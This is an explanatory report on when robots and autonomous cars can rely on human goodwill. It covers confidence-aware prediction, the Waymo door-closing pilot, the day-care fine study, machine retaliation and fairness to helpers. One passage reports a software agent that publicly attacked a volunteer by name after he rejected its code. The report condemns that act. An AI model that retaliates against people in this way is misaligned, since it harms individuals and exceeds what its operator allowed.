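Suppose a car starts with two equally likely possibilities: either its model of a driver is right and the driver will do what it predicts 95 per cent of the time, or the model is useless and the driver will do so only half the time. If the driver does something unexpected, the probability that the model is right drops from 50 to 9 per cent. The driver then has to act as predicted four times in a row before that probability is back above 50 per cent. The car's confidence in its model therefore falls much faster than it recovers, which is reasonable when a wrong prediction could cause a crash.

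Fisac and colleagues also made older observations count for less, because a predictable person may become less predictable. Their robot, a small drone, rejected any point on its path where the predicted probability of a collision exceeded 1 per cent. They tested it in simulation on 48 recorded walks by 16 people and compared it with two other drones, one with fixed high confidence and one with fixed low confidence.

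When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone generally kept further away from them and still arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the adaptive drone arrived several seconds sooner than the other two while keeping a similar distance from people. However, the people in the recordings couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that people won't. The method suits a machine that should stay out of people's way, but a car that has to merge also needs a way to benefit when a driver makes room.

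*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a car with a safety monitor that takes control when a crash might become unavoidable. A worst-case monitor guards against anything the other driver could physically do, so it often stops a merge that would have gone well. The paper's monitor instead estimates whether the other driver is following the car's lead or expecting the car to follow, and ignores actions that would be very unlikely for a driver in that role. If the driver's behaviour stops fitting either role, the monitor goes back to guarding against anything the driver could physically do.

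They simulated merges into a roundabout, with 20 encounters for each type of driver:

| Simulated driver | Monitor | Collisions | How often the monitor intervened (their index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Worst case | 0 | 23.3 |
| Cooperative | Confidence-aware | 0 | 4.7 |
| Distracted | Worst case | 0 | 42.1 |
| Distracted | Confidence-aware | 0 | 41.7 |
| Distracted | Always trusts its model of cooperation | 25% | 11.3 |

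With cooperative drivers, the car's reward was 28 per cent higher than with the worst-case monitor. With distracted drivers, the two rewards were practically identical, so the car fell back on full caution. Assuming that the driver would cooperate led to a collision in a quarter of the encounters. Tian and colleagues also tried a monitor that tracked its confidence but, like the drone's, assumed that people ignore the machine. It had no collisions with cooperative drivers either, but it intervened about as often as the worst-case monitor.

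Zero collisions in 20 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent, which is far too high for road use. The distracted driver also held the controls constant and departed from the model's predictions early enough for the car to detect it. Someone who slows down as if to make room and then changes their mind would leave the monitor much less time to detect the change.

The method also has to run fast. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier demonstrations used slow robots because prediction was slow, and involved at most two people. Their version runs many simulated futures at once on a graphics processor, updates its predictions 125 times a second and handles several people, which makes the approach more practical in places such as grocery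 shops. But faster predictions don't show whether shoppers want to make room for the robot.

### Replacing goodwill with incentives

Where goodwill is too unreliable, a designer can give people another reason to cooperate. Payment rewards them for helping, sanctions such as traffic fines punish them for refusing, contracts oblige them to help, and liability makes them pay for the harm they cause. These methods can work on people who feel nothing for a machine and on free riders who would never help anyone. They also make the deal explicit, so helpers know what they will get.

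Waymo's robotaxis, for example, cannot drive on after a passenger leaves a door open until somebody shuts it, according to Euronews (2026). Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash confirmed that they were running a pilot in Atlanta that alerts nearby delivery drivers and pays them to shut the door. *Waymo is paying DoorDash drivers to close robotaxi doors left open by customers*, in The Independent, cites a driver who reported being offered $6.25, plus $5 for proof that the door was shut. Fortune (2026) put the top payment at $24.

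A fleet can need such a service even when goodwill is very reliable. If 99 per cent of passengers shut the door, a fleet that gives 10,000 rides a day still has 100 stranded cars a day. Rescuing them at $11.25 each costs $1,125 a day, and the cars may block traffic while they wait. Euronews reports that the companies expect future Waymo vehicles to have automated doors, which would remove the need for help.

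Payment has to bring in enough extra help to cover its cost. If it raises the rate of help from p₀ to p₁, and everyone who helps receives m, it pays when

(p₁ − p₀)(C − W) > p₁m

Suppose a stranded robot needs a $20 visit from staff unless a passer-by frees it, and 60 per cent of calls for help succeed without payment. The average cost is $8 per breakdown. If an offer of $2 raises the success rate to 80 per cent, the cost falls to $5.60, including the payments. But if people find the offer insulting and only 50 per cent help, the cost rises to $11, because the company gets less help and pays for what it used to get free.

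### Fines that made people less considerate

The best-known evidence that an incentive can backfire comes from day-care centres. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay with them. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The averages below come from the figures for individual centres.

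| Late collections per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first weeks of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres that introduced the fine, and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had avoided being late out of consideration for the teacher, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also give an explanation in which parents' feelings don't change. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have expelled the child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. Lateness rose over three to four weeks, as it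 would if parents were testing how the centre would react.

The explanations lead to different advice. If the fine displaced consideration, a company that charged people for blocking its robots might lose goodwill that it couldn't easily recover. If the fine only showed how mild the penalty was, a higher charge, or a warning of harsher penalties for repeat offenders, might work. Gneezy and Rustichini suppose that nobody would be late if the fine were very large.

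*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a short note by the same researchers, reports a repeat of the study at ten other centres. This time they kept records for individual families, and managers agreed to let the economist Ariel Rubinstein call them to check. Lateness rose again under the fine, especially among families who had often been late before, and rose further after the fine ended. But in later survey experiments, online participants who imagined themselves as day-care parents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once it was gone. They also gave little sign that the fine weakened their social motives.

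The surveys don't refute the field results, because participants had no real teacher waiting and didn't have weeks to find out how much lateness would be tolerated. But the field results come from one pair of researchers and a small number of centres in one country. Together, the surveys and field results support the claim that a small fine can backfire, but give no reason to expect that it usually will.

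In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (2008), the economist Samuel Bowles reviewed other experiments on the subject and argued that incentives can backfire by signalling that selfishness is appropriate, teaching people over time to be more self-interested, or making them feel controlled. He also held that well-designed laws and policies can harness self-interest for the common good. In his later book, *The Moral Economy*, he makes the stronger claim that incentives can amplify people's selfishness, as Kranton summarises it in the review *The Devil Is in the Details*.

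These mechanisms matter most where people already help. Most people in the American trust game betrayed the AI, so payment would have displaced little goodwill there. But office workers who hold a lift for a robot without being asked twice may start to expect payment if some robots offer it. Waymo's passengers receive nothing from the door-closing scheme, but they may become less considerate if they learn that someone else will shut the door. A company can test whether payment has these effects by introducing it in some places first and recording how often people help before, during and after the trial.

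### Whether a machine should retaliate

A machine can also protect itself by ceasing to cooperate with people who exploit it. A language model did this in repeated games by mostly copying its partner's last move. The retaliation only needs to be strong enough to give exploiters a reason to stop. For example, a shop can stop giving discounts to a customer who lied to get earlier ones, but still serve them.

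On the road, many forms of retaliation are dangerous. A car could discourage drivers from cutting in by braking late, but this would work only if the car sometimes risked a crash, which would also endanger passengers and following drivers who had done nothing wrong. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules this out because it requires a car to avoid an accident if it safely can, even when the other driver is at fault. Refusing to make room at the next junction is safer, but if the car can't recognise the driver who cut in, it punishes whoever happens to be there.

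Machines also make mistakes about who is exploiting them. Suppose that 1,000 drivers cut in front of a company's cars and 100 of them do it to take advantage. If the software recognises 90 per cent of the exploiters and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the others, it punishes 90 exploiters and 90 innocent drivers, even though it judges nine drivers in ten correctly.

Mistakes can also lead to repeated retaliation. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns each player 70 points, two players who copy each other's last move cooperate until one misreads a cooperative move as a betrayal. They then take turns exploiting each other and average 50 points each. A second misreading can leave both defecting for 30 points each. A machine that occasionally forgives a betrayal lets cooperation resume, but it also suffers a few more losses to real exploiters.

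An owner can authorise a machine to withhold the owner's own favours, such as discounts or visits to an office, but has no right to authorise it to put someone in physical danger, publicly attack their reputation, or refuse them something they are legally entitled to. The volunteer Scott Shambaugh exploited no one when he rejected a software agent's code, and the agent's attack on him by name went beyond anything its operator could have permitted. If someone deserves a penalty, the machine can keep a record and pass it to the police, a court or a responsible manager, who can hear the other side. Anyone placed on a shared blacklist needs a similar hearing, because one company's error could otherwise shut them out of a whole city's robot services.

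Reporting also carries a safety risk, since a fleet that identifies everyone who blocks it becomes a surveillance system. For a minor offence like stepping in front of a delivery robot, it may be better to accept the loss. If the losses grow too large, the company can change the route or add a staff member without deciding who is guilty.

### Fairness to the people who help

A machine may gain from cooperation while its helpers lose more than it gains. The break-even rule misses this, because C includes only the machine's payoff. If cooperating costs the helper and others k, and the designer gives this cost equal weight, the rule becomes

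p > (S − W)/(C − k − W)

In the slower merge, the car gains 10 seconds if a driver makes room and loses 40 if nobody does. If every driver who has to slow down loses 2 seconds, the result depends on how many there are:

| Drivers delayed | Total delay for others | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 seconds | 80% |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 83% |
| 3 | 6 seconds | 91% |
| 5 | 10 seconds | Merging never pays |

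A self-driving car shouldn't push in ahead of five drivers, even if all of them would let it. A car that considers only its own travel time would ignore the delay to them and keep relying on their patience.

The total time gained or lost doesn't determine who should bear the delays. If a company's cars join the road at the same junction every morning, the same commuters lose time each day while passengers elsewhere gain it. The company can spread the delays by varying its routes, much as Carnegie Mellon's office robot varied whom it asked for help. It can also make up for them by having its cars make room for others at least as often as others make room for them.

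Being able to refuse without penalty is part of what makes a request fair, and it also makes consent easiest to establish. A driver who sees a car signalling can decide whether to let it in, but one who finds the car already in the lane has to brake, so braking is no evidence of consent. A system that learns from such encounters would record both responses as cooperation and overestimate how willing people are to cooperate. Designers should therefore exclude forced responses from the data they use to measure goodwill.

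Money can also go to the wrong person. At the day-care centres, teachers took turns staying with the children whose parents were late. The fines went to the owner, and the teachers got nothing extra. They had taken the job knowing it included some waiting, but they had not agreed to a fine that doubled the lateness. A robot company would create the same unfairness if it charged careless customers and kept the money while shop staff or passers-by did the extra work.

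Paying the helper corrects this, as in Waymo's pilot, where a delivery driver can decline the job and is paid for accepting it. But payment does nothing for the motorists stuck behind the car, and the fair solution for them is a door that shuts itself. When a company can remove a burden on strangers at a reasonable price, their willingness to put up with it is a poor reason to leave it in place.

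A design can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The office robot's requests for help at the lift meet nearly all of them. A delivery robot may need only a harmless push, but the company still benefits from work done by strangers. If the worst case is dangerous, the design should not rely on goodwill, whatever its other merits. Designers can often fix the other faults by paying helpers, asking less often or measuring again.

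| Condition | Case for relying on people | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the worst outcome is | If nobody helps the office robot at the lift, it waits or looks for someone | If a bus doesn't yield to a car that pulls out, they collide |
| Whether the forecast comes from people who know they face a machine | Japanese players returned an AI's trust 56% of the time, above the break-even rate of 43% | Americans returned a person's trust 75% of the time, but an AI's only 34% |
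| Whether cooperation lasts | People kept cooperating with a language model that stated its rule and could retaliate | Drivers in a simulator learned to pass a car that kept making them slow down |
| Whether the machine can notice a refusal in time | A simulated car that tracked its confidence had no collisions with distracted drivers | The same car crashed in a quarter of encounters when it always trusted its model |
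| Whether people can easily refuse | Anyone at the lift can ignore the office robot | Volunteers must read a bug report before they can safely reject it |
| Who gains from the help | The office robot runs errands for people in the same building | Day-care teachers stayed late while the owner kept the fines |
| Whether a reasonable alternative exists | The office robot has no arms and cannot press the lift button itself | Automated doors would let a robotaxi leave without anyone's help |
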